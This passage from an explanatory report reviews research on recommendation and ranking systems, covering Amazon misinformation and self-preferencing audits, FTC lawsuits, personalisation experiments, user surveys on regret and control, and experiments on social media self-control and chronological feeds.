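Some of this reflects the searches, which included "anti vaccine books", a phrase presumably typed by people looking for such books. But searching for just "vaccine" also returned almost entirely misleading results under at least one of the five sort orders. Sorting by newest arrivals generally gave better results than Amazon's default order.

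Item-to-item filtering could produce this pattern without anyone at Amazon favouring such books. If people who buy one anti-vaccine book often buy another, the software will link the two as it links tents and sleeping bags. The researchers did find that pages for misleading products recommended more misinformation than other pages did.

Juneja and Mitra also gave bots a week of shopping history. Bots that only clicked on misleading products got more misinformation on their home pages than bots that also added the products to their baskets. The researchers see this as a nudge towards misinformation for people who are interested but have not decided to buy. A more ordinary explanation is that a shop has less reason to offer alternatives once someone has chosen a product. Either way, a nurse who clicks on a misleading book to see what her patients are reading may get more such books than if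 she had put it in her basket. The audit is more than five years old, so it cannot show how Amazon treats vaccine searches today.

Recommendations can also be biased in whose products they show. Amazon sells its own brands alongside other companies' and runs the auction in which they all compete for ad space. *When the Umpire is also a Player* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) compared the "Customers who viewed this item also viewed" list with the list of sponsored products on the pages of 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries on Amazon's Indian site. The sponsored list favoured Amazon's own brands significantly more on every measure in the study. For backpacks, the sponsored recommendations outnumbered the unpaid ones by about three to two.

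Sponsored products should favour whoever pays for them, but nobody outside Amazon could tell who, if anyone, paid for the company's own ads. When the US Congress asked about this in 2019, Amazon replied that it decides how to use its space based mainly on what customers will find most helpful. The audit did not test whether Amazon's backpacks were worse or more expensive than the ones they displaced, so it is better evidence of unfairness to other sellers than of harm to shoppers.

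Dash and colleagues treat the unpaid list as an unbiased baseline, but they also note that ads can affect it later. If an ad leads more people to view a backpack, it may then rise in the list of what customers viewed. Their comparison could therefore understate the advantage that ads give Amazon's brands.

### The court cases

The FTC, which lost its monopoly case against Meta, has a similar case against Amazon. It and 17 states sued the company in September 2023, alleging among other things that Amazon filled its search results with irrelevant ads. The trade magazine INVISION lists related claims that Amazon replaces unpaid results with paid listings and deliberately puts its own products first. The FTC argues that a company with little competition can make its search results worse without losing customers. If so, shoppers get little protection from being able to leave.

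Amazon replied that the FTC had confused normal retail practices with anticompetitive ones, according to RTTNews. The judge dismissed some of the states' claims but let the FTC's case proceed (Fortune, 2024). No court has yet decided whether the allegation about ads is true. The trial is due to start on 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*.

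The FTC and 22 state attorneys general brought a separate case on 31 August 2026 over the prices that advertisers pay. They allege that Amazon secretly inflated prices in its ad auctions for more than seven years (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, *Maryland, FTC Sue Amazon Over Secret Ad Surcharge Scheme*, 2026). Amazon denies this and says the complaint offers no evidence of harm to shoppers.

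In its defence, Amazon estimates that shoppers are 58% more likely to see ads for products they would consider than if it had ranked ads by bid alone. This is some evidence that the ads are not chosen at random, but it does not answer the 2023 allegation, because it only compares two ways of choosing ads. To find out whether ads make a search worse, Amazon would have to compare them with the unpaid results that would otherwise fill the same space. Amazon has a strong reason to keep the ads in any case, since they earned it almost $69 billion in 2025, according to NPR's *The U.S. sues Amazon again*.

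Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement in 2025 is separate from both of these cases. It resolved a government allegation that Amazon's web pages manipulated people into joining Prime and made it hard to cancel. That dispute was about interface design, so the settlement is not evidence that Amazon's recommendations manipulate anyone.

### What shoppers gain from personalisation

The evidence that personalisation helps people is better for shopping than for social media. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, reports an experiment on 555,800 Alibaba customers. On a summer day in 2019, Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose home page recommendations for a random group of them. This group saw mostly popular products and clicked on 1.1% of the recommendations, compared with 4.5% in the other group. A summary by the business school USC Marshall (2023)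 adds that their purchases fell by 81%.

That last figure covers only purchases made through the home page recommendations. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that customers made up for 52.8% of the lost sales by searching. Sales through search rose by 6.4%, which implies that they had been nearly seven times as large as sales from recommendations. By a rough calculation from these figures, total spending through the two channels fell by about 5%. People could mostly still find what they wanted, but with more effort.

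Small merchants with unusual products lost the most, as did customers who were new to the site or lived in smaller towns. A list of bestsellers serves people with common tastes fairly well, but it gives a maker of left-handed scissors almost no chance of reaching a buyer.

The same experiment offers some evidence that recommendations influence what people look for. Without personal data, the software showed customers more than four times as many furniture and grocery products as it did with personal data. Those customers then viewed 26% more of these products in their search results. Yuan and colleagues call this "demand formation". Some of it may be a change in preferences, but much of it may only be that people were reminded of things they needed, as when someone sees garbage bags and remembers that she has run out. The experiment lasted seven hours, which is too short to show whether anyone's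 tastes had changed.

In a much longer test, Korganbekova and Zuber (2024, *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*) compared personalised rankings with bestseller lists for 9 million shoppers over two years at the US furniture retailer Wayfair. Shoppers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they had bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again from the same category. Zuber works for Wayfair, which has an interest in the result, but the fall in returns is hard to dismiss, because returns should have risen if personalisation had mainly tempted people into purchases they regretted.

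Returns are still an incomplete measure of regret. A shopper may keep a chair because sending it back is a nuisance, or she may like the chair but wish she had saved the money.

In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov study whether a retailer uses personalisation to steer people towards profitable products. In a randomised experiment at a large online retailer, personalised rankings led people to search more and buy more than bestseller lists did. The researchers then used a model of how people search to infer what the retailer's software was optimising for. The software gave weight to profit, but personalisation still substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay for it.

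So a ranking that favours the shop can still leave shoppers better off than a cruder ranking would, though they might be even better off if it didn't favour the shop. The estimate also relies on revealed preference, so an impulsive purchase counts as a gain even if the buyer would rather have resisted it.

Higher prices could undo some of the benefit. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI-Driven Personalized Pricing May Not Help Consumers* describes simulations in which sellers used learning software to set their prices. When the shop ranked products to suit each customer, the software settled on higher prices, because cutting a price did less to move a product up the rankings. Shoppers found better matches but ended up worse off overall. Nobody has shown that this happens on Amazon, but experiments like Wayfair's would probably miss it, because sellers generally charge both groups of shoppers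 the same price.

### Whether shoppers can tell

Human and Jones (2024) ran an experiment for the UK government, *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, in which 8,009 people chose headphones in a simulated online shop. Participants first described what they wanted and how much they could spend. The shop then ranked 432 products at random, by how well they suited the participant, by a mix of suitability and revenue, or by the participant's household income. The table shows overspending relative to the product that best matched what the participant had asked for.

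| Ranking | Chose the best match | Average overspend | Found the site trustworthy | Found the ranking trustworthy once explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% | −£15.60 | 73% | 58% |
| Suited to the shopper | 19% | £3.41 | 73% | 69% |
| Suitability and revenue | 6.6% | £7.96 | 73% | 59% |
| Household income | 1.5% | £17.17 | 73% | 57% |

The second ranking had an advantage because the researchers used its own formula to decide which product was the best match. The study also involved no real spending. People trusted the site equally under all four rankings, and their opinions diverged only after the researchers explained how the rankings worked. Of those who had seen the income-based ranking, 28% said knowing how it worked made them uncomfortable, compared with 20% for the ranking that suited the shopper.

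The trial also tested a message telling people how the shop ordered its products. The message made no significant difference to what they chose, but the researchers showed it only with the ranking that suited the shopper, where people had little reason to change their minds. It would be more useful to test a message telling people that the shop ranks by revenue.

When three prominent positions in the shop had no label, 38% of participants chose a product from one of them. Marking those products as sponsored reduced this to 30%. On a real site people have to notice the label first, and in a survey of more than 2,000 Amazon customers that Dash and colleagues cite, half did not realise that Amazon's product pages carried ads. That survey result is more relevant than any of the sales figures to accounts of manipulation that require hidden influence.

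Research on shopping mostly measures what people click, buy and return. There seems to be much less research on whether real shoppers feel manipulated or whether recommendations change what they believe. The good results from Alibaba and Wayfair are therefore evidence that personalisation helps people find products, but they don't address the other complaints. The lack of studies isn't evidence of harm either. Given the UK trial, though, customers' trust in a shop doesn't prove that the shop treats them well.

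Beliefs matter most for products like the vaccine books. To measure how recommending these books affects parents, Amazon would have to withhold the recommendations from a random group of customers and, some months later, ask customers with and without the recommendations about vaccines.

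## What users say: surveys and interviews

In the UK headphone trial, people trusted a shop that was steering them towards more expensive products. Social media users complain much more. They describe losing evenings to the app, feeds that seem to know them too well or misread a single click, and buttons that do nothing. They may be wrong about how the software works, but only they can say what they meant to do when they opened the app and whether they were glad they had used it.

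### Staying longer than intended

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) used a phone app to log each visit that 21 Android users, mostly undergraduates, made to social media over a week. After 1,445 of these visits, the users rated their regret from 1 to 7 and compared the time they had spent with the time they had intended to spend. The median visit lasted 1.4 minutes, and average regret was 3.46, a little below the midpoint of the scale.

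Regret was tied much more closely to overrunning, or spending longer than intended, than to duration. Even six minutes can annoy someone who only wanted to answer a message. In a statistical model with both factors, the coefficient, which measures how steeply regret rises with each, was 0.72 for overrunning and 0.18 for duration. Without overrunning in the model, the coefficient for duration was 0.36, so allowing for people's intentions halved its apparent effect.

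The comparison somewhat favours overrunning, though, because the phone measured duration, while participants reported both the overrun and the regret themselves, in the same questionnaire after the visit. Someone who regrets a visit may decide in hindsight that they only meant to look for a minute. Asking people about their intentions beforehand would avoid this, but it might make them stick to their plans.

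About 80% of the variation in regret was between visits by the same person rather than between people, so dividing users into those who regret social media and those who don't is misleading. Regret was higher at night, even after allowing for the longer visits people make then. It also seemed higher when people had come straight from a work app, but that difference was too uncertain to rely on. YouTube and TikTok had the highest average regret, at 3.80 and 3.61. X, which also ranks its main feed by engagement, averaged 2.53, though it accounted for few of the visits.

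### What people regret looking at

For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) used an app to capture the screens of 17 Android users every five seconds for a week. Each evening, the users reviewed the images and rated their regret. The researchers then used a language model to sort 34,313 screenshots from Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, Reddit and Snapchat by activity. Its labels agreed with human labels 79% of the time. The researchers left out X because even people often could not tell its For You feed from its Following feed in a screenshot.

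Participants most regretted viewing recommended posts and reading comments. They had fewer regrets about viewing posts from accounts they followed, and the fewest about searching and messaging. The visits they regretted most were those they began with no particular goal. One participant was less likely to regret using Facebook as "a nice break" than using it to put something off.

When participants opened a social media app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time. On Instagram, they tended to start with messages and accounts they followed, then drift towards recommended posts after about a minute. They regretted visits that departed from their plans only slightly more than visits that didn't.

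Facebook and Instagram also rank posts from accounts that users follow, so these results are more about where posts come from than how software orders them. People may also turn to recommended posts when they are already bored or avoiding work, and would then regret the time whatever the app showed them. Two participants called the recommended posts "random", even though software had picked the posts to suit them. This suggests that a feed can be good at holding someone's attention without seeming to match their tastes.

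### Losing track

Some people become so absorbed in their phones that they cannot remember what they have been reading. Psychologists call this normative dissociation, an everyday loss of awareness of oneself and of time that can also happen on a long drive or during a film. Baughan, Zhang and colleagues studied it in *I Don't Even Remember What I Read* (2022) by giving 43 American Twitter users a replacement app, Chirp, for four weeks.

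Nearly half of the participants in one study dissociated while using social media, the researchers wrote in an article for The Conversation. Participants often felt disappointed afterwards and wished they had done something else. But absorption was sometimes a welcome break, and some found the time meaningful because they were connecting with real people.

Chirp's home page showed tweets from followed accounts in chronological order, so people can enter a dissociative state without any engagement ranking. Ranking might still make dissociation deeper or more common, but Chirp had no ranked version to compare. Interface changes did reduce it, including lists that ended, labels showing what people had already read, usage statistics, and a prompt every 20 minutes to choose whether to continue. In the University of Washington's *people enter a dissociative state when using social media* (2022),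 Baughan recalled that one participant, who used Twitter for work but kept "getting sucked into this rabbit hole of content", felt safer with these features.

In *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024), a small study, 53% of participants said they had lost track of time and stayed longer than they intended. The review *Scrolling through adolescence* summarises a survey of 633 Chinese adolescents, in which those who reported a more distorted sense of time on TikTok also reported more problematic use. Enjoyment was unrelated to problematic use.

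People who say they lose track of time may not be especially bad at estimating it. Jiang, Yan and Yang (2025), in *Losing Track of Time on TikTok?*, had 56 Chinese students watch short videos on their own accounts and read articles, for either about 5 or about 16 minutes each, and asked them only afterwards how long each task had lasted. The students' estimates were no more distorted for the videos than for the articles. An experiment this small could easily miss a modest difference, and 16 minutes in a laboratory is not much like a night of scrolling in bed. Still, people who say "I lost track of time" may often mean that they stayed longer than they wanted, rather than that they misjudged how long they stayed.

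### Home-made theories of the algorithm

Users can't see how posts are ranked, so they form their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. Early research found that some people did not know software was selecting the posts they saw. The title of one such paper, by Motahhare Eslami and others in 2015, quotes a user who had attributed the absence of someone's posts to their relationship: "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]".

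Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, collected more recent theories in seven workshops with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, some of them self-diagnosed. In each two-hour workshop, participants arranged their experiences of feeds on a board by frequency and effect on well-being, then designed a platform that would suit them better. The researchers took notes but did not record the discussions, so the quotations may not be exact.

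Participants often found that one action had too many consequences. One said that after liking a single psychology quote, "all of my timeline fills up with inspirational quotes". Another complained that the software treats a like for one of a creator's videos as a like for all the others, however different they are. Sharing worried people more, because they believed it changed the recipient's recommendations as well as their own and might reveal something about their mental health. Milton and colleagues trace this to the merging of two systems. A like used to be mainly a message to another person, but now it also instructs the ranking software, and users cannot do one without the other.

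Almost every participant said that the features for showing disinterest did not work. One had blocked a source of unwanted posts "like seven times" and still saw the content. The same person's feed had somehow gone from science and gardening to anti-vaccine videos, with no way to reset it. Milton and colleagues call this inability to connect one's actions to what the feed does next "entanglement". It left participants frustrated and anxious, and some felt helpless to stop content that upset them.

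Some of the participants' theories fit the published evidence well. Participants thought that platforms count an angry comment as interest, and X's formula does. But one participant's belief that "any engagement is positive" is wrong about X, which penalises predicted mutes and blocks.

Users' belief that the buttons do nothing is harder to judge. In Kaplan and colleagues' audit of TikTok, pressing "Not Interested" reduced cooking videos to nine or ten in every 200. The button has worked for someone who is tired of recipes, but someone who never wants to see another video about self-harm would notice each one if as many still appeared, and could reasonably conclude that the button had failed.

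Feeds can also feel intrusive. One participant had searched for symptoms of a mental illness and thought the search had "crossed over" into their feed. Others feared that anyone who glanced at their screen would guess what they had been looking at. But participants also took comfort in seeing "other people's hyper-specific experiences" that resembled their own, and they enjoyed swapping videos with friends and family. A heavy video first thing in the morning could spoil one participant's whole day, yet participants did not want to lose such videos altogether. The platforms they designed kept personalised recommendations but added ways to steer them, such as separate feeds that users could switch on and off, or an "incognito" mode in which their activity would not affect later recommendations.

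Participants also had theories about companies' motives. One said that companies "know their algorithm is addictive", though a workshop with users cannot establish what companies know. This distrust of the platforms made participants find reminders to take a break patronising and react with anger, though one found similar reminders helpful when they came from video creators.

Milton and colleagues chose people with mental illness because feeds may be more harmful to them than to other people, and they asked about well-being throughout the workshops. Most participants were also young, white and female. The workshops are good evidence that these experiences occur and of how people explain them, but they cannot show how common the experiences are.

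### How many people feel in control

For that, researchers need larger and more representative samples. In October 2025 the polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over for Cybersmile, a group that campaigns for users to have more control over their feeds. Cybersmile's *Forced Feed* (2026) reports these results:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Feel in control of their algorithm and what they see | 36% |
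| Want more control over it | 65% |
| Want more insight into how it decides what they see | 69% |
| Do not understand how algorithms work on social media | 40% |
| Know they can dislike videos or mark them "not interested" | 77% |
| Have tried to change their feed after seeing harmful or unwanted content | 50% |

The wording makes it easy to agree, because people can wish for more control without giving anything up, even if they already have plenty. The other 64% may not all feel out of control, since some may have had no firm view. But twice as many people know about "not interested" or disliking as feel in control, which suggests that ignorance of the buttons is not the main problem.

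Most people in the six-country survey that Lisa Harrison described would have kept personalisation, so users who want more control don't necessarily want personalisation removed.

For a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Engagement-driven Strategies on Social Media*, Bol (2026) surveyed people about whether they found 12 techniques manipulative, including infinite scroll, autoplay and matching posts to a user's mood. After reading a description of each technique, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with statements such as "I find this strategy manipulative" and "I would like to be able to disable this strategy". They rated usefulness separately, so they could call a technique both useful and manipulative. Bol measured their sense of control with another statement, about whether the amount of time they gave to social media felt like their own decision.

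Average manipulation ratings for the techniques ranged from about 2.5 to 3.5, close to the middle of the scale, with infinite scroll among the highest. People who felt less in control of their use tended to find the techniques more manipulative and to say that the techniques kept them online longer than they wanted. The strongest correlation was between finding the techniques manipulative and wanting to be able to turn them off, at 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match).

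Perceived manipulation and loss of control could be connected in several ways. The techniques may weaken people's control, and people may notice. Or people who are unhappy with their own habits may look for something else to blame. A general dislike of social media could produce the same pattern, because it would affect every answer a person gave.

Bol's survey cannot show what share of the public feels manipulated. It had 51 respondents, mostly aged 18 to 24 and recruited through his own network. He also excluded anyone who skipped or answered "I don't know" to more than a fifth of the manipulation questions, so people without an opinion are barely represented.

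Another problem is that people can rate a technique as manipulative without having encountered it. One of the 12 techniques was holding back likes and delivering them later in a batch, and Bol notes that there is no hard proof that any platform does this. For hidden techniques like this one, the ratings measure what people think of a description, not whether they have felt steered by the technique.

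### The addiction label

In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that many users overestimate how addicted they are, and that talk of addiction makes them feel worse. They surveyed an approximately representative sample of 380 American adults who used Instagram. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Psychology* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media contribute to the gap. Over three years, they found 4,383 American news articles with the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 with "social media habit".

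The figure of 2% depends on how strictly researchers define addiction. *Social media addiction*, a paper on attachment and personality, cites a meta-analysis in which prevalence estimates ranged from 0 to 82%, with averages of 5%, 13% or 25% depending on how strict the definition was. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), psychologist Esther Rincón pointed out that the standard diagnostic manuals contain no such condition. Natalia Martín-María, also a psychologist, noted that the study's participants were 44 years old on average, and wanted to see it repeated with people aged 12 to 30, who use these apps most.

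Despite the gap, people may be right to say they have lost control. Clinicians look for a cluster of symptoms such as craving, withdrawal and continued use despite harm, but a woman who says "I'm addicted to Instagram" may only mean that she keeps opening it when she would rather not. Anderson and Wood would call that a habit, and they write that strong habits are "notoriously difficult to control with willpower alone". They therefore accept much of the complaint, but dispute that it should be called an addiction or treated as one. They recommend removing whatever triggers the habit, for example by silencing notifications or keeping the phone out of sight.

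Their second study was an experiment with 824 Instagram users. According to Techdirt's *The 'Social Media Addiction' Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026), an opinion piece that quotes the paper at length, one group first spent about two minutes reading a US Surgeon General's warning that frequent, excessive social media use is addictive and reflecting on their own "addictive" use. This group felt less in control, blamed both themselves and the app more, and recalled more failed attempts to cut back than people who answered the same questions without this introduction.

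If two minutes of reading can lower people's sense of control, answers about control depend partly on what respondents have just read or heard. Bol's respondents rated each technique after reading a description of how it worked, and Milton and colleagues' participants spent two hours discussing feeds and mental health. A company might also make users feel more in control by telling them that they are in charge, without changing the feed. Even without such encouragement, users can rate a feed too favourably, as they did when Epstein and colleagues asked them how well X's feed matched their values.

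The experiment does not show which group saw itself more accurately. People who had read the warning may have exaggerated their failures or remembered real ones that the others had forgotten. Records of the time limits participants had set and then overridden would help settle this, as would experiments that measure self-control from behaviour.

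## Experiments on self-control and time spent

Economists can study self-control by offering people a way to restrain themselves and seeing whether they take it, rather than asking whether they feel addicted. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did this with about 2,000 American adults in *Digital Addiction* (2021) and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

They treat addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. A habit forms when using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. She has a self-control problem when she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance. Either can occur without the other. Someone who practises the piano every evening, for example, may have a strong habit and be glad of it.

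### Bonuses and limits

The researchers recruited Android users aged 18 to 64 through Facebook and Instagram ads in spring 2020, and analysed the 1,933 who completed the twelve-week study. An app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which came to 153 minutes a day at the start. "Social media" in the 31% estimate therefore includes web browsers, at 44 minutes a day, but not TikTok.

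To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Without any habit, their use would have returned to its earlier level as soon as the payments stopped.

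The bonus alone provides little evidence about self-control, since most people will do less of something if paid to. So the researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day. A person who always sticks to her plans has no use for such a tool. Nobody was paid to use it, but 89% set limits tight enough to restrict them at some point, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

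Most participants could override a limit, some at once and others after a wait of up to 20 minutes. The limits they chose would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day. The actual fall was only 22 minutes, mainly because people overrode the limits, and about 12 of those minutes moved to other apps on their phones. This suggests that the failed attempts people report in surveys are often real, though not every override is a failure. A woman who allows herself 20 minutes of Facebook may have good reason to stay longer on the day her sister posts wedding photos.

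Participants were mostly aware of their overuse. The control group in Allcott and colleagues' experiment underestimated their future use by only about 4%. Participants also correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, yet they hardly acted on this knowledge. People who knew three weeks ahead that the bonus was coming could have made it easier to earn by weakening their habit early, but they cut their use by only 5 minutes a day in that time.

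### From 22 minutes to 48

The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, but the 31% estimate corresponds to 48 minutes a day. Habit explains the difference, because using an app less this month makes it less tempting next month.

A rough calculation shows how this works. After the bonus ended, 34% of the original reduction remained in the next three weeks (19 ÷ 56) and 21% in the three weeks after that (12 ÷ 56). Suppose that the effect keeps fading at the same rate. Someone who resists 22 minutes of temptation every day will then eventually save:

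22 × (1 + 0.34 + 0.21 + 0.14 + …) ≈ 42 minutes a day

The researchers' full model, which also allows for how far ahead people plan, gives 48. More than half of that figure therefore comes from the model and not directly from the effect of the limits. The model assumes that habits fade at a steady rate and that the limits removed self-control problems completely. If the limits removed only some of them, as the overrides suggest, the true figure is higher. But the surveys guided people to set limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect the tool would have had less effect without this guidance.

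The participants were also younger, better educated and more often female than American adults in general. Adjusting for such differences raised the estimate. The study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than before. But their answers about 2019 did not suggest that their self-control had been much better then.

In *Digital addiction*, a paper for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to the same experiment and show how much people differ. Self-control problems account for an average of 48 minutes a day, but for less than 10 minutes among 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes among 13%.

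They also estimate that overuse costs the average user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American users. Other estimates they cite value a single platform's benefit to Americans at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. A person can therefore spend too long on an app and still be better off with it than without it. Using the apps less had modest benefits in the experiment. People who received the bonus reported better concentration and less distraction, but no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

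### Staying because others stay

Some people without self-control problems still use an app they wish did not exist. If a student's friends all arrange their weekends on Instagram, she may wish none of them used it but still be better off staying. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

They tested for it in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students, who put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They told students that a computer might later make them a random offer, which they would receive only if their earlier answers implied that they would accept it. A student who asked for too much could therefore miss a deal she would have liked. The table shows the average answers of students who used each platform.

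| Four-week deactivation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when other participating students have had an offer to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participating students, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |

(Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, gives $59 and $28 for TikTok, which are figures from an earlier version of the study.)

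The first and last rows show that people demand money to give up TikTok but would pay to abolish it. Both can be true if quitting while everyone else stays is worse than staying. If a campus without TikTok has a value of zero, the average user is at −$24 when she and everyone else are on it. If she quits alone, she loses another $55 and ends up at −$79. She is therefore better off staying, although she would prefer a campus without TikTok to either option. An economist who looked only at the $55 would wrongly conclude that TikTok makes her better off.

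In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked students who wanted a platform gone why they still used it. The most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. Fewer mentioned addiction. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, where missing out should matter much less, and found no trap.

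The averages don't show how much the students disagreed. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something to have everyone leave. Yet only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Perhaps some students liked the idea of a month's break for the whole campus but didn't want to lose TikTok for good.

The sample may also over-represent people who like the idea of a break, since only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram one agreed to join the deactivation study. Students thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had only about a 45% chance of happening. Their doubt probably doesn't explain the result, because those who thought the deactivation more likely were keener to see the platform go. Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that organises group breaks from social media,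 so they now have a commercial interest in the finding.

A trap and an addiction call for different remedies. A time limit can help someone who scrolls for longer than she planned, but it does nothing for a student who stays because her friends do and needs them to leave with her. In an experiment on a proposed US ban of TikTok, the same researchers and others also found that people valued other social apps substantially more if everyone had to leave TikTok than if they left alone (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*).

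The trap does not depend on engagement ranking either. A chronological feed full of party photos can make a student who isn't on the platform feel left out. Still, a company can make being off its platform worse. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without an account. They also suspect that companies may design feeds and notifications to increase the fear of missing out, but their experiment did not test this.

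Overuse and traps can also reinforce each other. If a man spends an extra hour a day posting because he cannot stop, his friends miss more by staying away.

### How much is due to ranking

None of these experiments changed how a feed ranks posts, so the 31% estimate does not measure how much use ranking causes. Better evidence on ranking comes from Twitter, which kept a random group of users on a chronological feed after it began to rank its home feed in 2016. By the time of *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), this holdout group included nearly two million daily active accounts.

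People in the group without the ranked feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than people with it, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. The figure comes from Bandy and Lazovich (2023), *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*. Their data were from November 2021, five years after the experiment began, so the difference was not just a brief reaction to a new feed. In Meta's 2020 experiments, chronological feeds also reduced the time people spent on its platforms.

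The Twitter experiment is strong evidence that the whole ranking system, as Twitter ran it, kept people reading. It is weaker evidence about engagement optimisation in particular, because a company's normal ranking also includes rules about quality and variety. The chronological feeds in such experiments usually keep some of these rules too. Nearly everyone else on Twitter still had a ranked feed, so the experiment could not show what would happen if all users switched to a chronological feed and began to post differently.

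The 38% may include posts that people were glad to read, while the 31% covers only time they would not have chosen in advance, so comparing the two figures does not show that ranking explains all the overuse. Suppose a man sees 100 posts a day on a ranked feed and 62 on a chronological one, and would ideally see 80. Switching him to the chronological feed removes the 20 posts he regrets, but also 18 that he wanted.

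Bandy and Lazovich studied Twitter posts that were abusive but did not break the platform's rules. Such posts made up a slightly smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one, but people with the ranked feed saw more of them in total because they saw more posts overall.

Allcott and colleagues suggest that a feature is addictive, rather than merely engaging, if people would choose in advance not to have it but use it when it is there. Twitter could have applied this test by offering the same time limits to users of both feeds. If users of the ranked feed had wanted to cut a larger share of their time, the ranking would have been making self-control harder. If both groups had wanted to cut the same share, the extra time spent on the ranked feed would probably have been about as welcome as the rest.

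### Scrolling and autoplay

Changes to an app can also affect control without altering the ranking. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, had 20 people aged 21 to 28 use their own TikTok accounts on a tablet. Fifteen were current users and five had stopped using TikTok within the past six months. Each person tried four versions of the For You feed, in varying order, for 4 to 12 minutes each. One version stopped after a fixed number of videos until the person asked for more. Another kept each video paused until the person pressed play.

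After each session, participants answered 11 questions about how much in control they felt, then estimated how long they had been watching. A higher score means a stronger sense of control.

| Version of the feed | Sense of control | Average overestimate of time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal TikTok | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| Paged scrolling | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Press to play | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

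Participants felt significantly more in control when they had to press play, while the effect of paged scrolling was too small to distinguish from chance. With only 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from paged scrolling. Participants also had to press play more often than they had to ask for another page, so the result may reflect how often they had to act rather than anything specific to autoplay.

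Participants nevertheless preferred paged scrolling. One said they open TikTok "to let myself be carried along" and would find constant tapping frustrating. People can therefore dislike the design that makes them feel most in control, and they may be right to do so if they want to switch off for ten minutes after work.

The experiment measured participants' feeling of control more than their actual control, because the researchers ended each session and participants never had to stop on their own. In a longer study, researchers could ask people each morning how much time they want to spend on TikTok, then give them either a ranked or a chronological feed, with or without autoplay. Comparing their plans with their use over several weeks would show how much each feature adds to overuse.

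### The comparison with television

A defender of feeds can reply that people also watch more television than they plan to, and nobody thinks the broadcaster has taken control of their lives. This reply has some merit, because self-control problems are common where no recommender system is involved. When Allcott and colleagues asked people which activities they did too much or too little, exercise, saving for retirement and eating well ranked ahead of social media.

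Television came below social media on that list, but the researchers had recruited participants through ads on Facebook and Instagram, which probably favoured heavy users. Participants also wanted to spend less time on games, video streaming and messaging apps, so they did not single out social feeds. On average, though, they were content with their use of email, news and maps, and wanted slightly more time for music and podcasts.

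The comparison shows that overuse alone is not evidence of manipulation or harmful ranking, though overuse can still be harmful. Someone who spends 100 minutes a day on Instagram or old detective series against her own wishes has lost some control over her time. If she had the same trouble with both, the case for blaming Instagram's ranking would be weaker, but she would still have reason to want a limit that works.

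A ranked feed can change what it shows a person after she stays up late using it, whereas a broadcast television channel doesn't change its schedule in response to one viewer. This difference matters for self-control, and researchers could test whether it makes feeds harder to leave than television by offering television viewers the same bonuses and limits. If those viewers chose equally strict limits and overrode them as often, personalised ranking would probably explain little of why people find it hard to stop.

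## Experiments that switch the ranking algorithm on or off

In two large experiments, researchers randomly assigned people a ranked or chronological feed on their real accounts and later surveyed their political attitudes. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, removing the ranking had no detectable effect on those attitudes. On X in 2023, removing it also had no detectable effect, but introducing it moved opinions to the right.

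### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

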